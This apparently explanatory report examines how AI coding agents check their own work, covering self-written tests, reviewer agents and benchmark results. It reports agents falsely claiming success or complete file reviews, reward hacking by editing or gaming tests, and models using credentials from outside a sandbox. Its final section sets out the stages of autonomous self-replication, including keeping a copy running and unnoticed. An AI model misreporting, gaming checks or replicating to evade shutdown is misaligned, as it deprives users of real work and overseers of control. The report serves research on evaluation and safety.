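Lean established that the classification follows from its axioms and definitions, but people still have to judge whether the definitions are right. This is harder than for Fermat's Last Theorem because the classification's statement covers 18 infinite families of groups and 26 individual ones. If a definition is slightly wrong, the proof could be correct but prove a slightly different theorem. Definitions also have to fit together for others to build on them. Axiom faced this problem again when it formalised the Stacks Project, a large mathematical reference work. Mehta (2026), in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop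 out of mathematics*, reports that a Lean expert at the company at first had to teach the agents a sense of taste.

### Work without an exact reference

The main objection to generalizing from these projects is that ordinary software work has no exact reference to test against. In MirrorCode, the original program, its documentation and the example tests together specify precisely what the new program must do, so the agent only has to decide how to build it. A company that wants a new booking system can't give the agent a finished one for comparison. Many software projects go wrong in deciding what to build, and for that decision the agent has to write its own tests from an incomplete request.

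The objection is right about new products, but a good deal of paid software work does have a reference. Companies often rewrite old systems in a newer language, and the old system can then supply the expected outputs. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how Fable 5.2 helped rewrite a service from Python to Rust. The new version started about 26 times faster. Results from MirrorCode should carry over fairly well to such jobs, but owners usually want some behaviour to change, and the old system can't supply the expected outputs for those parts.

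Programs that must follow a public standard, such as compilers and file converters, are nearly as favourable, because existing test suites and rival programs can be used to check the work. For most other software, someone would have to build the check first. Carlini's experience suggests that this can take most of a project's human effort, even when the agents start with good test suites and a mature compiler. For a small product, building the check could take more work than writing the software by hand.

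Agents can also work for a long time without an exact reference. Business Today describes another demonstration in which Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days to build a prototype operating system with drivers, windows, a login screen and an installer. The agents could check many parts directly, for example by starting the machine or reading back a saved file. But no set of tests defines a finished operating system, so no figure like gotree's 2,000 out of 2,001 shows how much is missing.

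## When the agent writes its own tests

When a task comes without a reference program, a proof checker or finished tests, an agent usually writes its own tests. It bases the tests and the code on the same interpretation of the request, so a mistake in that interpretation can end up in both.

### A test that repeats the misreading

Suppose a company's invoices are due 30 days after the end of the month they are issued in, and a user asks an agent for a function that calculates the due date. The agent overlooks the part about the end of the month and counts 30 days from the invoice date. For an invoice dated 10 March, the function returns 9 April instead of 30 April. The agent also writes a test that expects 9 April, so the test passes.

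The test can still catch some coding mistakes. If the agent had given February 30 days, for example, a test with a February invoice might have exposed the error. But the test can't detect a difference between what the agent meant to write and what the user asked for. Testing ten more invoices wouldn't help, because the agent would work out all ten expected dates the same way. For this kind of mistake, the false-pass rate f in the retry formula is close to 1.

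Code and tests can also miss the same case. If the agent doesn't think of invoices with no date, it probably won't write code to handle them or a test for them.

When an agent's code fails a test the agent wrote, the result is also ambiguous, because the test may be wrong. *TDD-Agent* (2026), which describes a system that revises code and tests together, notes that an agent may change correct code to satisfy a wrong test, or discard a good test to keep wrong code. In most of the system's failures, the final code and the agent's tests were consistent with each other but didn't match the request, so the code passed those tests and failed the project's hidden ones.

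One remedy is to stop the agent from changing the test to fit its code. In *ExecCritic* (2026), one agent writes a test from the bug report and the original code, and the system confirms that the test runs and fails on that code. A second agent then repairs the code but can't change the test. This would not have caught the invoice mistake, because that test also fails until the function exists, and a second agent with the same misreading would then write code that passes it.

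### Twenty requests in a row

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested what happens when agents have only their own checks and keep building on the results. Its benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request matches changes the project's developers actually made. Language models wrote the requests from the tests the developers had added, and three models checked that each request contained enough information to pass those tests.

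The agent receives the requests one at a time, each in a new conversation, and continues from the code it left after the previous request. After every submission, a grader runs the hidden tests for all the requests so far. The agent isn't told whether it passed, and the next request follows either way. Each of ten models attempted every chain of requests eight times.

The models completed about 95% of individual requests but only 51% of chains on average. A chain counts as complete if the final code passes every hidden test. Claude Opus 5.5 completed the most chains, at 67%, and Claude Opus 4.8 the fewest, at 39%. On average, the agent finished the whole chain without ever missing a request or breaking anything that had worked in 39% of attempts.

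Much of this drop comes from compounding. As in the earlier twenty-step example, a 95% chance on each request leaves a 36% chance of getting all twenty right, which is close to the 39%. Cuadron and Gupta found that the rate of first failures stayed roughly constant along the chain, so the drop alone isn't evidence that one mistake makes the next more likely. Agents completed some chains despite making a mistake, because they sometimes repaired it during a later request. But only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed along the way ever passed again, depending on the model.

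Language models examined the 4,787 failed requests from the first attempts and traced 795 of them, about 17%, to hidden tests that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it, rather than to agent errors.

### How an unnoticed mistake affects later work

Cuadron and Gupta had agents continue from different versions of the code to separate the effect of earlier mistakes from compounding. Across eleven models, when agents continued from their own code and it had passed all the hidden tests so far, their success rate on the next request was on average only one percentage point lower than when they continued from the developers' code. Agents can evidently build on their own work, at least as far as tests can measure.

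Unnoticed mistakes had a much larger effect. The table shows how often the next request failed its own tests, excluding failures carried over directly from the earlier mistake.

| Model | After verified work | After one unnoticed mistake | The same later requests, on the developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |

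The last column is needed because hard requests tend to come close together, so the request after a mistake is often hard anyway. This clustering explains none of the increase for Kimi K3 and about half of it for Fable 5, where the remaining difference of nine points could be chance. So the effect is real for some models, but smaller than a comparison of the first two columns suggests.

One chain shows how such a mistake arises. GPT-5.6 had added three decorators to a library for command-line programs. Decorators are markers placed above a function, in this case to register it as a command. Two of them also had to work alone. The next request, made in a new conversation, was to let programmers combine all three on one function. The agent saw that the decorators were only one commit old and concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It redesigned them so that the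 two no longer worked alone, and tested only the combined form. All 41 visible tests for that part of the library passed, but two hidden tests from the previous request failed and kept failing for the rest of the chain.

Breaking earlier behaviour in this way accounted for 44% of first failures on BOBA-Bench. An agent that remembers its earlier work might do better. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents that kept one conversation throughout. Each agent extended 73 features from real projects in two to ten stages, again with hidden tests and without being told the results. In runs where every stage had passed the tests for its new behaviour, later edits broke some of that behaviour only 7.3% of the time.

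The agents still didn't notice mistakes that had been there from the start. They passed 62.7% of first stages but completed only 28.5% of whole features. After passing a stage, they passed the next stage's tests for new behaviour 70.2% of the time, compared with 22.6% after failing one. The gap is almost the same when agents are compared on the same stages of the same tasks, so differences in stage difficulty don't explain it. It may be partly because weaker agents fail more often at both stages.

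In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier mistake. Three language models judged this from the agents' records, and a researcher who labelled 60 of the stages separately agreed with them on 56. Agents noticed the mistake in only 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them. Failure to notice mistakes seems to be the main obstacle to repairing them, although the mistakes agents notice may also be the easiest to repair.

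### How much a passing self-test tells

On BOBA-Bench, agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but the last test result barely predicted whether the work was correct. Most submissions followed a passing run, and these failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time. The rest failed about 9% of the time, an estimate based on the overall failure rate of 8.6% and the 59% of silent misses that followed a passing run.

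Wang and colleagues found much the same on harder tasks. Agents ended 73.8% of stages with a passing test they had written themselves, and 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. A passing self-test was especially unreliable after a failed stage, when only 24.5% of such stages passed the hidden tests.

Agents also use their tests to find mistakes while they work, and these figures count only the mistakes that remain afterwards. An agent that has revised its code until its tests pass has already removed most of the mistakes those tests could detect, so the figures don't show that writing tests is a waste of effort.

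Testing more of the specification helps a little. In about two thirds of FeatureArc stages, the agent's checks covered every acceptance criterion, and 54.9% of these stages passed the hidden tests. When the checks covered only some criteria, 42.1% passed. Another 239 stages failed even though the agent had tested every criterion, had not built on an earlier failed stage and had ended with a passing test. Just over half of these failures came from wrong logic or a misread specification, much as in the invoice example.

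Wang and colleagues examined 60 such stages to see whether the agent had enough information to avoid its mistake. In 34 of them, a specification the agent had received explicitly stated the first expectation its code failed to meet. In another 12, that expectation followed from the specifications. Checking the finished work against the request again might therefore have caught some of these mistakes.

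Agents also disregard their own failing tests. In 367 FeatureArc stages, the agent's last test failed, and in 321 of these the agent declared that the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before it. In only 23 of those cases had it checked by running the same test on the code it started from. The agents were sometimes right, since 45.2% of all stages that ended with a failed self-test passed the hidden tests, but a quick run on the old code would often have shown whether they were. In at least 43 of 300 sampled silent misses from BOBA-Bench, the agent's own test output had named a test that later failed in grading, so the agent already had evidence of the mistake when it submitted.

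Cuadron and Gupta also had four models write test suites from the request alone, without writing the code. The developers' correct solution passed these suites only 30% to 56% of the time, depending on the model. The suites rejected 13% to 84% of wrong solutions, but that range is imprecise because it comes from 7 to 20 projects per model. An agent that treated every failure in such suites as a bug would spend much of its time repairing code that already worked.

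### Agents that review other agents' work

A second agent might catch what the first one overlooked. Cuadron and Gupta tested this with 1,090 pairs of implementations from BOBA-Bench. In each pair, the same model had written one correct and one incorrect implementation of the same request. Each of the ten models reviewed every implementation separately, without knowing which model had written it, and could write and run tests.

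The ten reviewers were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Seven accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong versions. The other three, all GPT models, were stricter and accepted 40% to 55% of the wrong versions, but they also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, accepted the right version and rejected the wrong one in only 19% of pairs.

For single requests, 95% of submissions are correct before any review. Keeping only those that Opus 5.5 approves raises that share to about 96%. Using GPT-6 Astra as the reviewer leaves it at 95% and discards more than half of the correct submissions.

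The test was hard for the reviewers. Each wrong version had already been submitted as finished, so the obvious mistakes were mostly gone, and a reviewer may be more useful on rougher work. Some versions counted as wrong only because they broke something from an earlier request, and others may have failed because of an unfair hidden test. The reviewers also had to accept or reject a single piece of work, which is harder than ranking several runs of the same task, as Sun and colleagues' selector did.

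The strict reviewers accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong versions, compared with 37% to 52% of other models'. A model may interpret a request the same way when it reviews code as when it writes it, which would explain the difference. But these reviewers also accepted more of their own correct versions, so they may simply be more likely to accept familiar code. Either way, a different model is the better choice for a strict review.

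### Telling the agent that it failed

The researchers then gave the agent outside feedback. If any hidden test failed after a request, they told the agent that verification had failed, but not which tests, and gave it one chance to repair the work before the next request. In the benchmark's normal setting, where every request and every repair starts a new conversation, this raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. The ten models each gained between 1 and 22 percentage points, though three of those gains could be due to chance.

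The repairs also increased the share of chains in which the agent broke something that had worked, by 3 to 9 percentage points for every model. An agent that starts a repair in a new conversation has to work out again how the code is supposed to behave.

Repair rates depend heavily on the setting. In a separate experiment, five models kept one conversation for the whole chain, so they still had their earlier work in their history when they were told it had failed. They were told only once, and repaired 29% to 45% of their silent misses. After a successful repair, the next request failed no more often than after work that had been right from the start, allowing for small differences.

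For some models, Cuadron and Gupta also compared naming the failing tests with repeating the bare message. The table gives the share of misses repaired.

| Setting | Model | Told once that the work failed | Told repeatedly | Told once which tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation for the whole chain | GPT-5.6 | 30.0% | 44.3% after three rounds, 53.9% after eight | 46.4% |
| One conversation for the whole chain | Kimi K3 | 29.5% | 48.2% after three rounds, 58.7% after eight | 46.8% |
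| New conversation for each repair | Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 28.8% after four rounds | 44.5% |
| New conversation for each repair | GPT-6.1 Sol | 12.6% | 14.4% after four rounds | 37.1% |

In the continuing conversation, naming the tests once helped about as much as three rounds of rejection without details. In new conversations, even four rounds of such rejection helped much less than naming the tests once. As in the experiments on desktop software, an agent makes better use of a retry when it knows what was wrong.

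It is less certain how much of the benefit comes from the verdict rather than from a second look. Starting a new conversation on the broken code without any message did not help, but the researchers then gave the agent only the next request and didn't ask it to reconsider the old one. McFadyen and colleagues asked their agents to reconsider, and the agents improved on SWE-Bench Pro without any verdict. A similar prompt might have recovered part of the gain here.

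The verdict came from hidden tests, which a user wouldn't have. A user who tries the new feature might notice that it doesn't work, but could also reject correct work by mistake. In the continuing conversation, wrongly rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by at most 2 points for the two models tested. Rejecting half of the correct submissions removed most of the gain. So a somewhat unreliable outside check can still help an agent that remembers what it did. False alarms did more harm in new conversations, where wrongly rejecting one correct submission in ten led the agent to break something in roughly 4% to 11% of the resulting repairs.

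### False reports of success

When an agent's checks miss a mistake, its final message is likely to be wrong too. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 1,730 failed customer service conversations from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In 45% of failures on airline tasks and 47% to 48% on retail tasks, the agent told the customer that it had done something, such as issuing a refund, although the database showed that the task had failed. Rates ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

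On telecom tasks, the rate was only 3%. The simulated customer in these tasks could also operate the device and see whether the problem was gone, so the customer would probably correct an agent that claimed success too early. This fits the idea that an independent check reduces false reports, but Advani cautions that telecom was the only such setting and may differ in other ways.

In a second benchmark, AppWorld, agents work with simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. When agents failed and reported a status, they reported success 75.8% of the time. The models were old, GPT-4o among them, and the figure covers only agent designs that sometimes admitted failure, so it is a poor guide to current agents. Agents that falsely reported success had typically read a lot of data without changing anything. Many of them could have discovered this by reading back the state they were supposed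 to change.

Language models were poor at spotting these reports. Advani had five models judge the τ²-bench conversations with several prompts, including one that contained the full task specification. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65, mainly because they took confident wording as evidence of success. A simple program trained on word patterns did better. When each method could flag 10% of conversations for human review, the program caught 72% of the false reports and the best language model caught 13%. Half of the program's flags were false alarms, and it was less accurate on a new kind of task. It can help people decide which conversations to read, but an agent couldn't rely on it to decide whether to retry.

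Some false reports come from skipped work rather than a misreading. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested twelve models on reviewing a set of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent did not open every file, and in 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a full review in its final report or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that read everything. This kind of false report is easier to prevent, because the record of the agent's actions shows which files it opened. A short program could compare that record with the list of files and send the agent back to read any it skipped.

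### Improving the checks without outside feedback

The agents in the results so far mostly checked their work using their default methods. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Verify by Doing* that agents can do better when they try to improve their checking procedure. Their method gives one model two roles. The Actor does the task, and the Evaluator inspects the results with tools, for example by opening a saved spreadsheet and recalculating its totals. The model can revise each role's written instructions and procedures between attempts, while its weights stay the same.

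The method runs for three rounds, with two attempts at the task in each. After the first round, an editor, also a language model, can propose changes to the Actor or the Evaluator based on what the Evaluator found. A changed Evaluator replaces the old one only if a reviewer finds its reports on the same attempts better supported, regardless of which report the reviewer reads first. The Evaluator then helps select the best result so far. The method keeps a change to the Actor only if the changed Actor's new attempt is selected. The method uses no correct answers or benchmark scores.

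The table shows success rates with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. AutomationBench consists of office workflows such as updating customer records, and τ³ Banking tests whether an agent follows a bank's policies in conversation.

| Method | AutomationBench | τ³ Banking |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3% | 35.1% |
| Best of six attempts, chosen by the initial Evaluator | 31.2% | 40.5% |
| Best rival method without outside feedback | 33.7% | 45.4% |
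| Verify by Doing | 37.0% | 49.5% |
| A search method that uses benchmark scores | 42.6% | 56.4% |

On both benchmarks, the agents achieved roughly 70% of the improvement that another method achieved using the real scores. On AutomationBench, making six attempts and choosing among them added about nine points over a single attempt, and revisions added about six more. On the banking tasks, multiple attempts and selection added about five points, and revisions added about nine. The revisions also required extra computing power for inspecting, editing and reviewing.

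To test whether the checks had improved, Lin and colleagues let the initial and final Evaluators choose from the same six attempts. The final Evaluator chose a successful attempt more often, which raised the success rate by 4.6 points. Letting the Evaluator examine the results directly also helped. When it could only read the record of an attempt, the full method's success rate on AutomationBench fell from 37.0% to 34.3%.

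In one task, the initial Evaluator accepted a claim that a service was unavailable, although the Actor had never tried the service, and overlooked a restriction on the scope of the reply. After the method added an instruction for the Actor and a matching check for the Evaluator, the next attempt succeeded. In another task, the Evaluator found a contact sheet that the Actor had missed, and the Actor learned from this how to retrieve it.

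These results are compatible with the poor reviews on BOBA-Bench. An Evaluator that compares several attempts can be useful even if it can't tell whether any of them is right. Office tasks also leave records that an agent can inspect directly, whereas a mistake in a program may appear only with an input the agent hasn't thought of. The method also submits its best attempt whether or not it is good enough, and on AutomationBench 63% of those attempts were still wrong.

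The same model plays both roles, so both can also misread something in the same way. In one finance task, the Evaluator mistook a file's timestamp for the date of a business transaction and selected a failed attempt. The method also requires repeating a task from the same starting point, so it can't be applied directly once an agent has sent a message or made a payment that it can't undo.

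## When a check passes but the task is not done

A check someone else wrote isn't based on the agent's misreading of a request, but it can still mislead the agent. It may cover too little of the task, or the agent may pass it with a shortcut the check's author didn't intend. Some checks also reject correct work.

### Tests that cover too little

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 real software bugs, grades each fix with two groups of tests. One group fails until someone fixes the bug, and the other checks that the fix hasn't broken anything else. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines whether fixes that pass these tests would satisfy a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept.

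Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 bugs. Five models wrote the changes, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers either accepted each change or requested revisions, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. METR counted changes that failed the tests as rejected.

Since maintainers can disagree about the same change, METR also gave them 47 original human-written fixes that the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68%. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without it, the gap was 35 points, and maintainers accepted only a third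 to a half of the passing changes. joelbkr says the title uses "many" instead of "most" because of the adjustment.

Some of the rejected changes were false passes in the narrow sense, because they left the bug in place or broke other code. Others worked and only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of these problems, and notes that the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after a review. An agent working alone doesn't get a review either, and it has no reason to revise once the tests pass.

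The choice of check also greatly affects estimates of what agents can do. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% time horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. Both figures are rough because most of the benchmark's tasks are short.

The coding company Cognition built a benchmark, FrontierCode, that grades code changes by maintainers' standards for merging. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks and grading criteria for projects they maintain (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). A change scores zero if it fails any "blocker", a criterion that a maintainer would refuse to merge a change for failing. Other changes earn points for meeting the criteria, including readability and style.

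In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. When a warning had several lines, it sent only the first through the function and printed the rest directly. The program's output was the same either way, so a test of the output couldn't have detected the difference. But if a developer later changed where the function sends warnings, the lines of a single warning would end up in different places, a problem the maintainer had made a blocker.

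Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria than the previous version. It puts more weight on unstated requirements that an agent should be able to infer, such as fixing the same bug in a related part of the code. Claude Opus 5.5 led at release with 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version. Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 49.1%, according to Newsbricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade*. The share of its changes that clear every blocker is probably somewhat higher, because a change can clear them all and still lose points for quality, so 49.1% is not the share that maintainers would merge.

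Human reviewers miss things too. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition's audits often found edge cases that the merged version didn't handle. In one project, an agent working on an audit found a security hole in the merged code.

### Shortcuts

An agent can also make a check pass without doing what the check is meant to measure, for example by editing the test. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on the machine learning tasks in RE-Bench, which implies about 30% of runs. On one of those tasks, o3 did it in every run.

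METR suspects the difference arose because agents on RE-Bench could read the scoring code, which made the scoring easier to bypass and may also have prompted the agents to try. But the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the agents ran on different software.

METR found many of the shortcuts by looking at unusually high scores, so a program that retries a task and keeps the attempt with the highest visible score would tend to choose a fake result over a genuine one. METR excludes the cases it finds from its published results.

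The model often seemed able to recognize that its shortcut was unwanted. When METR asked o3 whether one such plan fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" all ten times, though it defended its approach on some other tasks. Telling it not to cheat made little difference. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review from the AI safety institute MIRI, reproduces METR's figures for one task. The model planned a shortcut in 80% of runs with the original prompt, and in 95% when asked to use only methods the designer had probably intended. Each prompt was run 20 times, so the increase could be due to chance.

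Measuring shortcuts normally requires someone to inspect the work. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this by changing tests to contradict the task. If a function should return 2, the changed test might require 3. They told agents to follow the task description, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any agent that passed had disregarded its instructions.

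When one expected value in a SWE-bench task was wrong, GPT-5 still passed 76% of the time. In another version, two tests required opposite results, so an agent could pass both only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. On short programming exercises with one wrong value, GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the time.

These models are from 2025, and newer ones appear to behave better. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on Anthropic's tests of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment for running agents. Agents could solve most scenarios only by escaping the sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

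The rates on ImpossibleBench may not have fallen as far, because tampering with a test is different from leaving a sandbox. Mythos 5.2 also more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested than earlier Claude models did, apart from Fable 5.2, which shares the same underlying model. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### Why retries favour shortcuts

An agent that retries until a check passes will stop at the first result that passes. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of solving the task and a 2% chance of passing the check through a shortcut, without solving the task. One in six accepted results will be a shortcut, however many attempts the agent makes. On a harder task, where the chance of solving it is only 1%, two in three accepted results will be shortcuts.

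A single attempt at the harder task has a 2% chance of producing a shortcut that passes the check, so the problem is easy to overlook. Over ten attempts, the chance rises to 18%, compared with 9% for a real solution. On a task the agent can't solve, any attempt that passes is a shortcut.

Failure may also make an agent more likely to take a shortcut. When Zhong and colleagues let agents submit up to ten times with feedback, instead of once, the average success rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks rose by three percentage points, from 80% to 83%. On tasks made impossible by contradictory tests, the rate of shortcuts rose by five points, from 33% to 38%.

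Still, that increase is small. If each submission had an independent 33% chance of containing a passing shortcut, ten submissions would include at least one 98% of the time. Models apparently tend to take a shortcut early on a given task or not at all. Agents may also have done much of their retrying before their first submission, by running the visible tests.

Training can similarly encourage shortcuts. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks, and whatever behaviour earns a high score becomes more likely. METR argues that this behaviour includes shortcuts, and that models then use them in tests that resemble their training.

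### Tests that reject correct work

In February 2026, OpenAI argued that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured progress among the best models. Many of the tests it had audited rejected correct solutions. Baker (2026), in *Passing tests are not enough*, notes that OpenAI's other objection was contamination, meaning models had already seen some of the problems in training.

Lu and colleagues describe how such tests can demand the exact wording of an error message or a function name that the request never mentioned. The tests can also check for behaviour that neither the request nor the existing code suggests. A model that remembers the original fix from training can pass anyway, so the two problems OpenAI found make each other worse.

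Other estimates suggest that faulty tests are fairly rare. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are flawed. In METR's merge study, maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests. These changes covered 27 bugs, and the maintainers found valid work for only one of them. That sample was small and not random.

Even a few faulty tests can cause a large share of a strong model's failures. Suppose that 5% of tasks have tests that reject every correct fix a model is likely to write. Those tasks would account for a tenth of the failures of a model that fails half of all tasks, but half the failures of a model that fails only 10%. A benchmark that is accurate enough to compare weak models can therefore be of little use for comparing strong ones.

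Retries can make up for occasional false alarms, but not for a test that requires an unstated function name, because it will reject the same correct solution every time. An agent that trusts the test will either use up its budget or replace correct work with something else. If the agent can see the test, it can follow the test instead of the request, as many agents did on ImpossibleBench.

Giving the agent another way to finish helps. Zhong and colleagues told agents that they could end a run by asking for human help if they found an error in the task. On tasks with contradictory tests, this lowered GPT-5's rate of shortcuts from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Success on ordinary tasks fell only slightly. This approach requires a person to be available to respond.

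Clear instructions had a similar effect in some settings. On short exercises with contradictory tests, GPT-5 took shortcuts 92% of the time under a loosely worded prompt, but 1% of the time when the prompt told it to stop and explain any faulty test. On the SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording lowered its rate only from 66% to 54%. The strict prompt told the agent what to do when a test was wrong. METR's instructions to o3 mostly told it what not to do, which may be why they had so little effect, although the models and tasks also differed.

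### Hidden tests

On ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests almost eliminated successful shortcuts, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks, presumably because they had lost useful feedback. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored their performance on ordinary tasks. Read-only access stopped agents from passing by editing tests, which was the main shortcut for the Claude models, but they could still write code that treats the tested inputs as special cases. MirrorCode combines the two approaches by showing agents some tests and hiding others.

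Hidden tests can still cover too little or reject correct work. The agents in METR's merge study couldn't see the tests, but maintainers rejected many of the changes that passed. Hiding tests also helps less if the agent learns the result after every submission, because it can then keep trying until something passes.

Good hidden tests also take a lot of work to prepare. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes how the data company built a benchmark from changes its engineers had already merged. Each task's tests had to pass with the real change and fail without it, and the task then had to pass 11 automatic checks and an adversarial review. Snowflake started with thousands of changes and ended up with 65 tasks.

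### Several independent checks

Different kinds of checks tend to miss different things. METR compared two ways of finding shortcuts in a set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, inspecting unusually high scores and having a language model read the records. Both methods found the same two cases, the language model found two more, and the high scores revealed a fifth. There may have been others that both missed. Both methods also raised many false alarms, so people had to review whatever they flagged.

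Language models used to detect shortcuts on ImpossibleBench caught 86% to 89% of them in short exercises, but only 42% to 65% in the larger SWE-bench tasks, which are the kind of work people most want to delegate.

FrontierCode combines more kinds of checks. It runs the project's tests, limits which files a change may touch and has a language model review the code. It also runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code. They must fail there, because a test that passes can't detect the bug. To avoid rejecting valid solutions, it can have a language model adapt the tests to the names and wording the agent chose. Lu and colleagues report a false-pass rate 81% lower than on SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark that McFadyen and colleagues used.

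METR warns that if developers penalise a model during training whenever a monitor detects a shortcut, the model may learn subtler shortcuts instead of giving them up. METR suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring code and then fixing those flaws.

### Grading by people

People can judge qualities that no test covers, but their verdicts vary. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human-written changes, even though they rated them about 90% of the way to acceptable on average. Many of those rejections were probably about finishing touches that maintainers disagree about. METR also expects people to find shortcuts harder to recognise as models improve, because a very high score can come from either a clever solution or a trick.

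FrontierCode requires most of its human work in advance. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each of the 150 tasks in its first version, or over 6,000 hours in total. After that, grading new attempts is automatic. This much preparation makes sense for a benchmark that many models will use, but not for a request that a user makes once.

For a single request, it takes less work to let tests discard the obvious failures and have a person review only what passes. At the acceptance rates in METR's study, a maintainer would review two or three passing changes for each one accepted.

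## Which steps of autonomous replication an agent can check for itself

Setting up a language model on another machine is easier to check than most of the software work described so far. The agent can send the new copy a prompt and see whether it answers, and nobody has to judge style or readability. But autonomous replication also requires the copy to keep running and to go unnoticed by anyone who would shut it down, and an agent gets much weaker feedback on both.

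### Six stages and their signals

The table divides the process into six broad stages. An agent could get access to a machine by renting it, which would involve payments and identity checks, or by breaking into it. The main experiments so far used machines that researchers had deliberately left open to intruders.

| Stage | Signal the agent gets | How soon | What could mislead it | Can it try again? |
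|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a machine | A command runs there and returns its output | Seconds to minutes | The machine is a decoy, or too small for the model | Freely in a test, but elsewhere the owner may notice failed attempts |
| Moving the model's files | The files there match the originals | Minutes to hours | Every file is present, but one is incomplete | Yes, at the cost of time |
| Starting the model | The program keeps running or stops with an error | Minutes | The program runs but never finishes loading | Yes, and the error often gives the cause |
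| Confirming that the copy can act | It answers a prompt, then completes a small task | Seconds for an answer, longer for a task | The copy can answer but can't use its tools | Yes |
| Keeping it running | It still answers after days and after restarts | Days or weeks | It has simply not failed yet | Only while the agent can still reach the machine |
| Remaining unnoticed | Usually none until someone acts | Possibly never | Nobody has looked yet, or someone is quietly watching | Rarely, because the agent can't undo a discovery |

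Moving the files, starting the model and testing the copy are ordinary system administration. An agent that hits an error can usually repeat just that stage instead of starting over. This was also true in the earlier twenty-step example, where one retry per step raised the success rate from 36% to 95%.

An answer to a prompt is the clearest sign that a copy has started, because it arrives only if the files are usable, the machine has enough memory and the program is running. It is weaker evidence that the copy can act. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes putting a very small Google model on a cheap home computer, with three rules and a list of three devices it could control. The model followed the rules, then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. This was not a replication test, but an answer to a one-line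 prompt would have suggested that the model worked. To check whether its copy can act, an agent has to give it a small job and inspect the result.

An agent has a harder time checking whether a copy will last, because a short observation can't distinguish a sturdy copy from a fragile one. A copy with a 1% risk of failing each day and one with a 5% risk will both very likely survive the first day, but the first has a 74% chance of lasting a month and the second only 21%.

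An agent may get no feedback on whether its copy has remained unnoticed. If the machine's owner finds the copy and switches it off, the agent sees only that the copy has stopped answering, which a power cut could also cause. If the owner watches the copy instead, the agent sees no change. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a Palisade Research paper (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), cites a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion, so an uneventful first day gives the agent little evidence about whether the copy has been or will be noticed.

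An agent that makes many copies of itself may not need this feedback. The working copies continue even if others fail or get shut down, so nothing has to check which ones succeeded. The number of copies grows as long as each one sets up, on average, more than one working successor before it is lost. An agent with a single copy to protect can't make up for the missing feedback this way.

### From separate tasks to a whole sequence

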